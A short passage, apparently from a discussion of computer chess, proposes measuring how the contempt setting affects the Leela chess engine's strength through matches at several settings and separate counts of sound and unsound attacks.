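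The effect of contempt on Leela's strength would be easy to measure by running long matches at several contempt settings, some against ordinary Leela and some against opponents of the assumed rating. The matches against ordinary Leela would show how much strength is lost when the assumption is wrong, and the others would show how much is gained when it is right. Counting sound and unsound attacks separately, as suggested for CHSM8, would show whether the extra risks were worth taking.
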